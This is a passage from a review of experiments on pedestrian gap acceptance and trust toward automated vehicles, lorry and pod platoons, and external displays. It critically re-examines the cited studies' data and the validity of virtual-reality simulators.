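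The Delft clips stopped before the vehicle arrived, so participants never learned whether it would have braked. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, no vehicle yielded, so anyone who expected automated cars to be more considerate had no reason to keep expecting it. In Kalatian and Farooq's experiment, cars braked for pedestrians both with and without a driver. None of these experiments gave people a strong reason to treat automated and human-driven vehicles differently, and the differences in behaviour were small or uncertain.

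In an experiment by Şahin and colleagues, participants delivered pizzas in virtual reality, knowing that only the automated cars would always stop. They crossed in front of those cars much more readily. This contrast suggests that expecting a car to yield matters much more than the "automated" label, although the experiments also differed in tasks, rewards and traffic.

*How Do Pedestrians' Perception Change toward Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a design in which automated vehicles use color to signal their policy toward pedestrians. On an unmarked road with several lanes, some vehicles negotiate with the pedestrian and show a yellow signal, while others refuse to yield and show a blue one. Participants who learn what the colors mean can tell the two policies apart, which they could not do if they knew only that the vehicles were automated.

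People can also discover a vehicle's driving policy for themselves. Kalatian and Farooq noticed that some teenagers, whose data they excluded from the analysis, had worked out that the virtual cars would always brake. The teenagers repeatedly stepped in front of a car to stop it, moved back until it set off, and stepped out again. Averaging over a whole session would hide this learning, because it would mix the first few crossings, based on what people believed on arrival, with later ones based on what they had learned from the cars' behaviour.

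Some participants do not notice that a vehicle is automated. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues did not mention automated vehicles when recruiting, and 23 of their 55 participants did not recognise the shuttle as automated. To those 23, the two vehicles differed in appearance but not in who was driving, which would weaken any effect of automation. Kalatian and Farooq showed participants what to look for, but they acknowledge that they should have checked afterwards whether people could tell the cars apart.

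Familiarity with automated vehicles may make pedestrians more or less willing to cross. KC and colleagues found that people who knew more about automated vehicles waited less at the kerb. In Delft, the people who recognised the shuttle were less willing to cross. Nuñez Velasco and colleagues suggest that these participants may have known the limits of current vehicles and expressed trust in future ones, which would explain why they reported more trust but were less willing to cross.

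This problem is greater in questionnaires. In a survey by Zhao and colleagues (2022), described by Ye and colleagues, 493 people in Australia reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human-driven ones. Respondents had no vehicle to watch, so they had little to rely on except the reputation of automated cars. Participants in virtual-reality experiments can see the car, which gives them a better basis for judgement.

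The cleanest test would keep the car the same and change only the person inside it. In one such experiment, 20 people wearing virtual-reality headsets could cross a single lane between two vehicles, and the driver of the automated vehicle was attentive, distracted or absent (US Department of Transportation, 2022). With so few participants, the experiment could reliably detect only a fairly large effect.

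Two experiments reviewed by Tran and colleagues included a similar comparison in tests of external displays. Participants rated the displays about the same whether the vehicle had an attentive operator or nobody inside, but they felt less safe when the operator was distracted. Seeing a distracted operator may therefore worry pedestrians more than seeing an empty seat, although these findings come from ratings rather than crossing decisions.

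### Driving style and trust

Jayaraman, Creech and colleagues (2019), in *Pedestrian Trust in Automated Vehicles*, studied only automated cars and varied how they drove. Thirty people, nearly all of them students, wore headsets and walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. Their task was to carry virtual balls across a two-lane, one-way street, which disguised the experimenters' interest in their crossing. The empty cars approached at 56 km/h, with gaps of 3 s three quarters of the time and 5 s otherwise.

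The three driving styles differed mainly in when the cars reacted and how far they slowed for a person waiting to cross:

| Style | Distance at which the car reacts | Speed for someone waiting | Maximum acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive | 50 m | 14 km/h | 3 m/s² |
| Normal | 30 m | 25 km/h | 5 m/s² |
| Aggressive | 10 m | 56 km/h (does not slow) | 8 m/s² |

Every car was supposed to stop for a person in its lane, but the aggressive car began to react only 10 m away. Braking at 8 m/s², a car needs about 15 m to stop from 56 km/h. If the stated maximum also limited braking, the aggressive car could not have stopped in time from full speed, and the participants who were wary of it had good reason to be.

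Participants trusted the automated cars less when the driving seemed more aggressive. The effect was weaker at a crossing with a traffic light, presumably because participants expected automated cars to obey a red light even when they drove aggressively.

The link between trust and behaviour is harder to interpret. When trust was higher, people stepped out with the car closer, which fits the idea that trust encourages risk. But they also waited longer. Jayaraman and colleagues had not expected this, and suggest that people who trusted the cars felt less hurried.

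The traffic light offers a simpler explanation. The analysis used the average trust in each experimental condition, and trust was higher in the conditions with a light. At a light, people wait for their turn and then walk past cars that have stopped a few metres away. This would produce longer waits and shorter distances even if trust had no effect on behaviour.

In a 2020 analysis, apparently of the same 30 people, Jayaraman and colleagues used data from the crossings without a traffic light to predict whether a pedestrian would accept a gap. Their support vector machine identified 73 per cent of the gaps that people accepted, compared with 52 per cent for a logit model. Without the distance to the vehicle as an input, the support vector machine identified 55 per cent. Removing the measure of where the pedestrian was looking made almost no difference, perhaps because nearly everyone looks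 at the traffic before crossing.

They combined these predictions with a simple model of walking to forecast where a pedestrian would be more than 5 s later. The forecasts were more accurate than those from a model that assumed people would keep moving as they were. An automated car could use these forecasts to start slowing early, but they would miss about a quarter of the people about to step out, so the car would still need to be able to brake for someone already in the road.

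### How researchers build the scene

Of the 31 experiments that Tran and colleagues reviewed, 15 showed a single vehicle and another 15 showed several. Only ten of those with several vehicles required participants to let one or more go by before crossing between vehicles. Some researchers add these earlier vehicles to give people time to settle into the task, so that they respond more naturally to the vehicle being studied.

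Three experiments used gaps between vehicles that were deliberately too short to cross, so participants had to wait for a vehicle to slow down or signal. This design is useful for studying yielding but cannot be used to estimate a critical gap.

Most experiments used simple streets, with traffic running in one direction in 27 and the automated vehicle in the lane nearest the participant in 22. Participants walked across the street in 23 experiments and answered aloud or used a controller in the other eight. The descriptions of only three experiments mention vehicle sound, although pedestrians who are looking elsewhere may depend on it.

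Only two of the 31 experiments, one by Chen and colleagues and one by Mahadevan and colleagues, mixed vehicles with different levels of automation in the same traffic. The second also included a partly automated car. Neither found that the mix significantly affected how people crossed, which is the expected result if pedestrians judge each vehicle by its movement and ignore whether anyone is driving. In Kalatian and Farooq's data, pedestrians waited longest on average in mixed traffic, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

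### What external displays change

Displays affect crossing decisions more consistently than automation does. In the experiments reviewed by Tran and colleagues, people decided faster and set off earlier when a vehicle signalled that it would yield, and displays generally made them feel safer. The green sign in Delft had about the same effect as an extra 1.2 s of gap. Pekkanen and colleagues estimated a similar effect for flashing headlights, but the two studies' methods differ too much for the similarity to mean much.

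The vehicle's movement still matters. *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* reports an experiment that varied both a light display and the time gap. When the car kept a constant speed, the gap affected crossing more than the speed, pattern or size of the light display did. However, the paper's figures show more refusals to cross at 5 s (417 of 640 trials) than at 2.5 s (262 of 640). Pedestrians usually refuse shorter gaps more often, so the labels may have been swapped or the gap may be defined in an unusual way.

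A display can describe what the vehicle is doing, as in "I am stopping", or advise the pedestrian, as did the coloured lights that Chen and colleagues tested. Advice is riskier because a gap long enough for an ordinary walker can be too short for a slow one, so a green light shown to both would be bad advice for the slow walker.

The car would also have to account for traffic it does not control. Participants in one experiment that Tran and colleagues reviewed worried that a display inviting them to cross might ignore vehicles in other lanes. After another of the reviewed experiments, the researchers recommended using displays only when it is safe to cross, because people more often misread what a vehicle would do when it was not going to yield.

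### When the display is wrong

A display that people rely on becomes dangerous when it fails. In *External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading*, Kaleefathullah and colleagues (2022) tested this with 60 people in a projection room. Over 50 trials, participants learned that a lit display meant the automated car was yielding. In two of the trials, the display lit up but the car did not slow down.

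The first time the display failed, 35 per cent of participants walked onto the road. They could see how the car was moving, but they acted on the display, which had been right until then. Their trust fell after the failure.

That percentage does not transfer directly to real streets, where a mistake could kill a pedestrian. But participants had learned to rely on the display within a single session. On a real street, people might see it work hundreds of times before it failed, which could make them check the car's movement even less. A gap-acceptance model fitted only to trials with a working display would not reveal this danger.

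A car's movement can also mislead pedestrians, who may think an automated car is yielding to them when it is slowing for traffic ahead. Lee, Sidorov and colleagues (2024), in *Hello, is it me you’re Stopping for?*, studied this ambiguity in a headset experiment with 30 people. The car slowed either for the pedestrian or for other traffic, and its signal was either familiar flashing headlights or an unfamiliar, slowly pulsing band of light. The researchers recorded both crossings and collisions.

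A display could resolve the ambiguity if it lit up only when the car was yielding to a pedestrian. People would then have to learn that a slowing car with an unlit display might speed up again, which would be hard on a street where most cars have no display.

### Other people at the kerb

Pedestrians often cross with others, but in 30 of the 31 experiments reviewed by Tran and colleagues, a single pedestrian interacted with the vehicle. In the other, Mahadevan and colleagues added virtual pedestrians, some of whom set off when the vehicles began to slow, while others waited until the vehicles had almost stopped. Neither behaviour significantly influenced participants. Şahin and colleagues did find that a virtual pedestrian influenced participants, but theirs also stopped the traffic.

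More recent experiments combine the presence of other pedestrians with other features of the encounter. In *Does Another Pedestrian Matter?*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2024) studied shared spaces, where pedestrians and vehicles use the same area. They varied the presence of another pedestrian, the display, the vehicle's driving style and the road condition. *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions* (2024) describes an experiment in which virtual pedestrians wait on both sides of a crosswalk while an automated vehicle brakes moderately, brakes hard or does not yield. Participants stand with their backs to the road and turn round when the vehicle is 30 m away, so they all have the same limited time to view the scene.

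Alam, Dey and colleagues placed 50 people at a virtual kerb next to a second pedestrian and varied whether the vehicle yielded and what its display showed. They measured how safe people felt about crossing, which may not match the gaps people would accept. With two people at the kerb, even a correct message can be ambiguous, because a car that signals "I am stopping" may have detected only one of them.

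The presence of other pedestrians also complicates the measurement of gap acceptance. If one person steps out and the car brakes, the next person can safely cross in a gap that was too short a moment earlier. Someone who follows may be copying the first pedestrian or may have noticed that the car is slowing down. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would need trials in which the other pedestrian steps out but the car keeps its speed.

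## Experiments on crossing between vehicles in a platoon

A pedestrian who crosses between vehicles in a platoon passes behind one and in front of the next, but could usually wait for the last vehicle to pass instead. Only a few experiments have studied this choice. Woodman and colleagues used pods travelling at up to 16 km/h, Ye and colleagues used lorries at 20 km/h, and more recent studies have used pairs of vehicles or long streams of cars.

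### Four pods in a row

Woodman and colleagues recruited 28 people, with an average age of 34, from two universities and the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for their headset experiment. Each participant watched 32 short scenes in which four pods passed at a constant speed with equal gaps between them. The scenes combined four speeds, four time gaps and two settings. One setting was a single-lane road with a pavement and markings. The other was a shared space where block paving covered the whole area and nothing separated people from pods.

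After each platoon, participants answered whether they would cross between the pods. They also rated from 1 to 5 how safe they felt with pods passing at that speed and distance. Of the 896 answers about crossing, 354 were yes, but nobody accepted a 2 s gap at any speed:

| Time gap | Accepted on the road | Accepted in the shared space |
|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0 of 112 | 0 of 112 |
| 3 s | 28 of 112 (25%) | 52 of 112 (46%) |
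| 4 s | 55 of 112 (49%) | 70 of 112 (63%) |
| 5 s | 70 of 112 (63%) | 79 of 112 (71%) |
| All | 153 of 448 (34%) | 201 of 448 (45%) |

On the road, acceptance reaches 50 per cent at a gap of about 4.1 s, which is within the range Pawar and Patil found for much faster, human-driven traffic. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because 4.1 s is an average over four speeds, and people's answers differed greatly between them.

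Participants also had little reason to cross between the vehicles, because Woodman and colleagues told them that walking round the back of the platoon was just as valid. This may be why more than a third of the answers on the road were "no" even for a 5 s gap. More people would presumably cross between the vehicles of a longer platoon. Some participants predicted that people would become frustrated if they had to wait more than a minute.

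A "yes" could refer to any of the three gaps in a platoon. In interviews, participants said they were more inclined to cross in front of the last pod than the earlier ones, although by then they had only a few seconds left to wait. They trusted the pods more once the first had passed, because they could see the path it took and judge its speed. Several said they would have hurried or run through the shorter gaps. Participants stood still and only answered a question, so the experiment did not measure starting times, walking speeds or safety margins.

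The simulation's setup can also affect which gaps people accept. In pilot runs, Woodman and colleagues found that people accepted clearly more gaps when the virtual eye level was too high, for example when someone 160 cm tall saw the scene from 180 cm. They therefore matched the view to each participant's height.

### Time and distance at low speed

Participants accepted more gaps when the pods were faster, even though the time gaps were the same at every speed. The distances between the pods were not:

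| Speed | Distance at 2 s | Distance at 3 to 5 s | Accepted on the road, 3 to 5 s | Accepted in the shared space, 3 to 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km/h | 0.6 m | 0.8 to 1.4 m | 17 of 84 (20%) | 33 of 84 (39%) |
| 4 km/h | 2.2 m | 3.3 to 5.6 m | 37 of 84 (44%) | 48 of 84 (57%) |
| 8 km/h | 4.4 m | 6.7 to 11.1 m | 48 of 84 (57%) | 58 of 84 (69%) |
| 16 km/h | 8.9 m | 13.3 to 22.2 m | 53 of 84 (63%) | 61 of 84 (73%) |

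These counts add up to 155 and 200 instead of 153 and 201, a discrepancy too small to matter here.

Part of the explanation is the size of a human body. Calculations of crossing time usually treat the pedestrian as a point, but a person walking across a road takes up about half a metre of the gap from shoulder to shoulder. A pod at 16 km/h covers that half metre in 0.1 s, while a pod at 1 km/h needs 1.8 s. The time that a pedestrian can actually use is therefore

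usable time = time gap − shoulder width ÷ vehicle speed

At 1 km/h, a 3 s gap leaves 1.2 s, in which someone walking at 1.2 m/s covers only 1.4 m. A 2 s gap leaves 0.2 s.

This explains much of the reluctance at 1 km/h, but not the rise in acceptance between 4 and 16 km/h. Usable time grows by only a third of a second between those speeds, while acceptance on the road rises by 19 percentage points. Adding a full second to the gap raised acceptance there by 13 to 25 points. People therefore seem to respond to the distance itself, or to how quickly the next pod grows in their view, as well as to the time.

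Looming correctly predicts the direction of the effect but underestimates how often people accept gaps at these speeds. Tian and colleagues' fitted curve implies that almost nobody would accept a 4 s gap, yet participants accepted 44 per cent of the 3 to 5 s gaps on the road when the pods travelled at 4 km/h. This may be because a vehicle moving at walking pace does not look dangerous even when it looks close.

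Woodman and colleagues report a critical gap of 0.56 m, the distance between pods at 1 km/h with a 2 s gap, and describe it as the largest distance that nobody accepted. It is actually the shortest distance in the experiment, and everyone also refused the 2 s gap at 16 km/h, when the pods were 8.9 m apart. At most, 0.56 m is a distance that these participants refused at every speed.

A 0.56 m spacing rule for operators would be stricter than necessary at 16 km/h, because a gap of 8.9 m was enough to deter every participant at that speed. At 8 km/h, an 8.9 m gap lasts 4 s, and participants accepted more than half of the 3 to 5 s gaps at that speed.

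A rule in seconds fits these data better, since no participant accepted a 2 s gap at any of the four speeds. But 28 people are too few to show that nobody ever would. If one person in ten were willing to accept such a gap, a sample of 28 would still include none of them about one time in twenty.

### Accepting more while feeling less safe

Participants accepted more gaps in the shared space than on the road but felt less safe there, with an average rating of 4.06 against 4.53. Woodman and colleagues use the interviews to explain this. Without a pavement, people felt exposed where they stood and could not tell where the pods would go, so crossing to the far side seemed a way to get clear of them. One participant said that in real life they would rarely step backwards to safety, and would move forwards or sideways instead.

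The two findings conflict less than they appear to, because the safety question was about how people felt when pods passed them, not about walking between the pods. Someone can dislike standing next to a pod at 16 km/h and still judge the 18 m gap behind it long enough to cross. At higher pod speeds, safety ratings likewise fell while acceptance rose.

The order of the scenes may also explain the difference between the settings. Participants saw the road first and the shared space after a break halfway through, and Woodman and colleagues report no group that saw them in reverse. Before reaching the shared space, each participant had watched sixteen platoons, 64 pods in all, pass at a constant speed without incident. Since people reported trusting the pods more after just one had passed, this experience could well have made them bolder.

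Chance is a much less likely explanation. Woodman and colleagues compared each person's answers to the same speed and gap in the two settings. In 49 of the 448 pairs, the person accepted the gap only in the shared space, and in one pair only on the road. (One table in the paper swaps the settings, but the text and the other counts support this direction.) Their significance test treats the pairs as independent, although each person contributed 16. Even so, a split of 49 to 1 is unlikely to be luck. Practice could easily produce such a split, and if it did, acceptance should also have risen gradually during the sixteen road scenes, which could be checked in the original answers.

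Woodman and colleagues suggest painting the pods' path on the ground so that people feel safer where they stand and are less inclined to cross. However, paint would not change participants' behaviour if the cause was that they had got used to the pods.

The experiment had no human-driven vehicles, so its only evidence about the effect of automation is what participants said afterwards. Fifty-eight per cent said the absence of a driver made no difference to their decision. Some 27 per cent said it made them more likely to cross, because they trusted a pod to stop more than they trusted a driver, and 15 per cent said it made them less likely, because the technology was unproven. When asked how pods should travel, 79 per cent preferred a few pods close together with no room to walk between them.

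### Nine lorries with growing gaps

Ye and colleagues showed 603 people a computer-generated video of nine automated lorries, seen from the edge of a single-lane road without a crossing. Each lorry was 9.5 m long and 4.1 m high and drove at a constant 20 km/h. The spacing grew in one-second steps, from 2 s between the first pair to 9 s between the last. Participants had to let the first lorry arrive, then made a single choice by pressing a button when they would cross.

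It is unclear how participants watched the video. Ye and colleagues describe a headset simulation, and the instruction refers to a button on a handheld remote. But they took part through an online survey platform that allowed one submission per IP address, which suggests that many used their own screens.

The paper also never defines the spacing. Ye and colleagues call it "headway" when they describe the lorries and "time gap" when they report what people accepted. At 20 km/h, a lorry of this length takes 1.7 s to pass, so the difference is large:

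| Stated spacing | People who accepted it | Share who had accepted by then | Clear time if measured front to front |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 5 | 0.8% | 0.3 s |
| 3 s | 56 | 10.1% | 1.3 s |
| 4 s | 86 | 24.4% | 2.3 s |
| 5 s | 211 | 59.4% | 3.3 s |
| 6 s | 140 | 82.6% | 4.3 s |
| 7 s | 44 | 89.9% | 5.3 s |
| 8 s | 50 | 98.2% | 6.3 s |
| 9 s | 11 | 100% | 7.3 s |

The mean accepted value was 5.35 s. If this is the time from the rear of one lorry to the front of the next, participants wanted longer gaps than pedestrians in most studies of human-driven cars. If it is the time from front to front, the road was clear for only 3.6 s, and their caution was not unusual. Five people accepted the 2 s spacing, which weakly suggests that it was measured from rear to front, because a front-to-front measurement would mean they chose to walk through a 1.6 m space between moving lorries. However, careless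 answers to the online survey would also explain their choice.

Ye and colleagues recommend keeping gaps short on main roads because 99 per cent of participants refused to cross at the 2 s spacing. To follow this advice, an operator would need to know whether it means 11.1 m or 1.6 m between lorries.

The gaps grew in steps of one second, so even with a clear definition, the mean accepted gap would overstate the critical gap by about half a second. Half of the participants had accepted a gap by about 4.7 s, estimated by linear interpolation.

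Because each gap was longer than the one before, the experiment cannot separate the effect of gap size from that of waiting time or the number of lorries that had passed. If gaps were measured from the rear of one lorry to the front of the next, the 5 s gap opened about 16 s after the first lorry arrived, and the 9 s gap after about 49 s. Impatience or growing trust in the lorries would have led people to accept shorter gaps than they would have at first. Anyone who noticed the pattern, however, had a reason to wait, because the next gap would be longer.

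The finding that people watched about five gaps before crossing adds no information beyond the mean accepted gap. The fourth gap was always 5 s and the fifth always 6 s, so either number can be calculated from the other.

The wording of the task could also have affected the result. Participants were told to press at the last moment they felt safe to cross. This instruction makes sense for a single approaching vehicle, but in a series of ever longer gaps, the last safe moment comes near the end of the video. Some of the 105 people who chose 7 s or more may have taken the instruction literally.

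Ye and colleagues attribute the high mean to the size of the lorries. They cite Figueroa-Medina and colleagues (2023), whose 48 participants accepted gaps averaging 4.0 s in virtual reality. Ye and colleagues' discussion describes the vehicles in that study as automated platoons, but their summary table lists them as human-driven and gives the average as 4.5 s. That study also used a marked crosswalk, unlike the experiment by Ye and colleagues. Ye and colleagues did not test cars or human-driven lorries, so they cannot tell whether size, automation or the growing gaps raised the mean.

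### Perceived risk and the accepted gap

The main aim of the lorry study was to explain why some people accept shorter gaps than others. Before the video, participants filled in questionnaires about their habits as pedestrians, their knowledge of lorries and automated driving, and their trust in both. Afterwards, they rated how dangerous it would be to cross in the situation they had seen.

Ye and colleagues analysed the answers with a structural equation model. Such a model combines several questionnaire items into one score for each attitude, then estimates a set of regressions that link the scores in an order chosen by the researcher. Its standardised coefficients give the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, for a change of one standard deviation in the cause. The accepted gaps had a standard deviation of 1.43 s, so the coefficients convert into seconds:

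| Influence on the accepted gap | Coefficient | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | +0.70 s |
| Considerate behaviour, directly | 0.30 | +0.43 s |
| Deliberate rule-breaking, directly | −0.16 | −0.23 s |
| Trust in automated lorries, directly | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.0 s |
| Trust in automated lorries, through perceived risk | −0.08 | −0.11 s |
| Mistakes as a pedestrian, through perceived risk | −0.17 | −0.24 s |

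Ye and colleagues conclude that trust shortens the accepted gap only by making the crossing seem less dangerous. By their figures, one standard deviation more trust lowers perceived risk by 0.17, and each unit of perceived risk lengthens the accepted gap by 0.49. The indirect effect of trust is the product of the two, −0.17 × 0.49 = −0.08, which amounts to about a tenth of a second.

Considerate pedestrians accepted longer gaps, with a coefficient of 0.30 of a standard deviation, or 8 per cent of the mean gap. The paper misreads this as an increase of about 30 per cent.

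The order of the questions weakens the claim about perceived risk. Participants rated the danger after choosing a gap, so the choice may have shaped the rating, since someone who has just agreed to walk between two lorries has a motive to call it safe. The model assumes that perceived risk came first. A good fit cannot confirm this, because a model in which the choice affects perceived risk might fit as well. Ye and colleagues also trained a neural network, which can capture curved relationships, and it ranked perceived risk, considerate behaviour and rule-breaking in the same order. However, the network has the same problem because it used the same answers.

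If the causal reading is right, some of the recommendations would backfire. Ye and colleagues propose external displays that reduce perceived risk and public education that builds trust in automated lorries, but in their model both would lead people to accept shorter gaps.

The sample was also unusual. Three quarters of the participants were men and 79 per cent were under 35. Forty per cent had worked in transport, and more than half had been in a collision as a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user.

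### Streams of cars with random gaps

*Assessing the Impact of Risk-Warning eHMI Information Content on Pedestrian Mental Workload* (2025) reports an experiment that presented gaps in random order, so that gap size was not tied to waiting time. Twenty-four people, mostly around 20 years old, sat at a monitor and watched streams of 73 cars travelling at 30 or 36 km/h. The time gaps, measured from the rear of one car to the front of the next, ranged from 2 to 6 s. The experimenters told everyone that no car would slow down. The paper calls the stream a platoon, but the cars only followed one another and were not linked.

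People were more likely to cross in longer gaps and in front of the faster cars, even though the two speeds differed by only 6 km/h. The effect of speed therefore does not depend on the gaps growing in a predictable order.

The main purpose was to compare external displays. Lights on a car showed green when it was at least 5.1 s away, yellow between 3.7 and 5.1 s, and red below 3.7 s. Some versions left out one or two of the colours. When every car had a display, people's decisions depended more closely on the length of the gap with all three colours than with yellow alone, red alone, or yellow and red. Green alone worked about as well as all three, perhaps because people read its disappearance as a warning. Each comparison rests on only 11 or 12 people, though each person made 432 decisions.

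In a stream of vehicles, such a light can mislead because its colour indicates when that car will arrive, not how long the gap in front of it will be. If two cars are 3 s apart, the rear car is about 5.5 s from the crossing line and shows green when the front car is still 2 s away. By the time the gap opens, the rear car's light is already red. Even with a 5.5 s gap, the green lasts only 0.4 s after the gap opens. Some participants complained that the colours changed too fast.

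Yang, Sun and colleagues, in *Neuroergonomic evaluation of risk-warning eHMI penetration rates in vehicle platoons*, used the same speeds and gaps but put displays on none, half or all of the vehicles. Acceptance rose more steeply with gap size when every vehicle had a display than when none did, so people distinguished long gaps from short ones more sharply, though they did not necessarily become more cautious overall. When only half the vehicles had displays, people crossed less often in front of the ones that did. They also had a higher mental workload and were less aware of the situation than when every vehicle had a display.

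Vehicles in a true platoon exchange data, so a display could in principle account for the whole group. *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) examines such linked displays. A linked display could show the length of the upcoming gap instead of one vehicle's arrival time.

### Walking between two shuttles

In *Understanding Pedestrian Behavior in Shared Spaces*, Li, Feng and Krueger had 51 participants wear headsets and walk across a virtual shopping street in Delft, inside a room of 10 by 5 m. One or two automated shuttles approached at 15 km/h, and when there were two, they were 3 or 5 s apart. The shuttles stopped for the participant in some trials and kept their speed in others. They came from different angles, and some carried a red or green pedestrian sign.

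In most trials, people crossed ahead of the first shuttle. The rest show what they did with the gap behind it:

| Gap between the shuttles | Crossed before the first | Crossed between them | Crossed after both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 130 | 2 | 61 |
| 5 s | 129 | 36 | 27 |

In both conditions, participants let the first shuttle pass 63 times. They then walked into 3 per cent of the 3 s gaps and 57 per cent of the 5 s gaps. *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, describes 3 s and 5 s as lying on either side of the critical range in earlier studies, and the results support this.

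Woodman and colleagues' participants were much more willing to accept a 3 s gap. At 16 km/h in the shared space, the 28 participants accepted 61 gaps in total. At most 56 of these could have been 4 or 5 s gaps, so at least 5 people (18 per cent) must have accepted the 3 s gap. People may well be more careful when they have to walk than when they only answer a question.

Other differences could have the same effect. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, participants who crossed before the first shuttle never faced the gap behind it, so those who did were probably more cautious. Some of them also saw a red sign on the shuttle, while the pods had no display.

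People hesitated more at the 5 s gap, stepping back an average of 0.18 times per trial, compared with 0.12 for the 3 s gap and 0.10 for a single shuttle. A gap near the critical value is the hardest to judge, so an operator who spaced vehicles this far apart would get more false starts as well as more crossings.

When the shuttles yielded, people crossed in front of the first one in 282 of 287 trials. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence about how people cross between two vehicles when the one behind is prepared to brake.

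A platoon that stops can create a different danger by hiding other traffic. Woodman and colleagues' participants complained that the pods were as tall as vans, so they could not see whether a cyclist or another pod was coming on the far side. *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026) describes a virtual-reality experiment on this problem. Two automated vehicles, either cars or lorries, approach in the near lane with the second 5 m behind the first. They begin to brake 23 m from the pedestrian and stop before the crossing path. A third vehicle then approaches in the far lane and may or may not yield. The pedestrian crosses in front of the platoon rather than between its vehicles, and has to judge a gap in a lane they can hardly see.

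### Untested conditions

None of these experiments used real vehicles. Woodman and colleagues planned to run a trial with real pods once they could control the risks. In the experiments where people walked, they met at most two vehicles in the same lane. No participant has yet had to choose between walking through a long platoon and waiting for all of it to pass, when the pressure to accept a short gap should be strongest.

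Researchers have also not tested a platoon that brakes for someone crossing between its vehicles. The vehicles in front could drive on, which would widen the gap, or stop to keep the group together, which would leave the pedestrian between two stationary vehicles that might set off again. People might learn to use either response to make room for themselves. The gaps in a real platoon would widen and narrow whenever it changed speed, but those between Ye and colleagues' lorries grew in a fixed order. Only the streams of unlinked cars shown on a monitor had gaps that varied unpredictably.

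It is also unknown whether pedestrians treat a platoon differently from unlinked vehicles with the same gaps. According to Ye and colleagues, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) observed human-driven traffic in Kanpur, India, and found that pedestrians had both a longer critical gap and a higher chance of accepting a gap in front of vehicles travelling in a group. These results are hard to reconcile, and the vehicles were not linked as they would be in a platoon. An experimenter could test this by showing all participants the same lorries with the same gaps and telling only half of them that the lorries were linked.

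## How crossing in virtual reality compares with crossing outside it

An engineer choosing the spacing between vehicles in a platoon needs to know whether pedestrians on a real street would accept the same gaps as study participants in headsets or projection rooms.

In *Revisiting Street Crossing Simulators*, Maruhn (2022) distinguishes absolute from relative validity. A simulator has absolute validity if people produce the same values in it as they do in reality. It has relative validity if a change in conditions shifts their behaviour in the same direction in both. Suppose that on a real street, half of pedestrians accept a gap of 4 s in front of a car and 4.5 s in front of a lorry. A simulator that gives 5 s and 5.5 s has relative but not absolute validity. It correctly shows that lorries make people more cautious, but its values would mislead anyone setting the distance between lorries.

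Maruhn worked with several set-ups, from laboratory headsets to cardboard phone holders used at home, and found absolute validity in none of them. Most comparisons with reality used human-driven vehicles, including all but one of those below.

### A test track and two simulators

In *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues (2021) gave the same task to three groups of 30 people aged 20 to 35. The first group stood beside a straight, 4.8 m wide lane on a test track near Munich. Two human-driven cars passed at 30 or 50 km/h with a gap of 1 to 5 s between them, and participants stepped forward if they would have crossed. Each person saw every combination of speed and gap twice.

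The other two groups saw a virtual copy of the track, with the same models of car, at a laboratory in Versailles. One group stood in a projection room whose screens formed a corridor, without stereoscopic depth or an image on the floor. The other wore a headset that showed stereoscopic images and a virtual body. Averaged over the two speeds, people accepted these shares of the gaps:

| Time gap | Test track | Projection room | Headset |
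|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0% | 1.7% | 0% |
| 2 s | 6.7% | 14.2% | 1.7% |
| 3 s | 47.1% | 44.2% | 23.3% |
| 4 s | 85.0% | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| 5 s | 99.2% | 92.5% | 93.2% |
| All | 47.5% | 45.0% | 36.0% |

Linear interpolation between these points gives the gap that half of people accept as about 3.1 s on the track, 3.2 s in the projection room and 3.7 s in the headset. The projection room result is close to the track result partly because people in the projection room accepted twice as many 2 s gaps as people on the track but fewer 4 s gaps, and these differences offset each other. People in the projection room distinguished less sharply between short and long gaps, which an overall acceptance rate does not show.

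In both simulators, people accepted significantly more gaps when the cars were faster, but on the track speed had no significant effect. Schneider and colleagues suggest that people in simulators rely more on distance than on time, which would produce the speed effect that perceptual models are meant to explain.

The experiment was too small to show whether speed mattered less on the track than in the simulators. In the fitted logit model, the speed coefficient was 2.0 on the track, 3.0 in the projection room and 3.1 in the headset, with standard errors of 1.25 to 1.5. The differences between the coefficients are smaller than any of these standard errors, and speed may have mattered on the track too.

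The difference in starting times is clearer. On the track, people mostly set off before the rear of the first car had passed their crossing line. In the simulators, the median start was close to the moment the rear passed the line when cars drove at 30 km/h, and after it at 50 km/h. For a 3 s gap, people in the simulators started 0.4 to 0.5 s later than people on the track.

The missing floor image may partly explain why participants in the projection room started late. The first car disappeared from view while it was directly in front of them, which made it hard to time a step behind its rear. But participants in the headset, where the car stayed visible, started almost as late.

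Participants' impressions contradicted their behaviour. People on the track thought they would take more risks in ordinary traffic, while people in the simulators thought they would be more careful there. Adjusting the results for these self-reports would have widened the difference between the groups.

### Safety margins without a crossing

Participants in this experiment did not cross the road, so Schneider and colleagues calculated each safety margin from the gap, the moment the participant stepped and the participant's walking speed. They had measured that speed beforehand by averaging leisurely and rapid walks. A negative margin meant the second car would have reached the crossing line before the participant had cleared the middle of the lane.

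By this calculation, 3.8 per cent of the accepted gaps on the track were unsafe, compared with 11.5 per cent in the projection room and 2.8 per cent in the headset. People started late in both the projection room and the headset, but those in the projection room accepted more short gaps, while those in the headset rarely accepted one. On the track, people who accepted a 2 s gap partly made up for the short gap by starting early.

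The calculation assumes that nobody hurries. To clear a 1.8 m wide car in the middle of this lane, a pedestrian has to walk about 3.3 m, which takes 2.4 s at 1.4 m/s. Someone who accepts a 2 s gap and starts 0.2 s late has a margin of −0.6 s. If they hurry at 2 m/s, they need only 1.7 s and just get clear. Several participants said they would normally adjust their pace to a short gap, and people who physically walked through Tian and colleagues' projection room did so.

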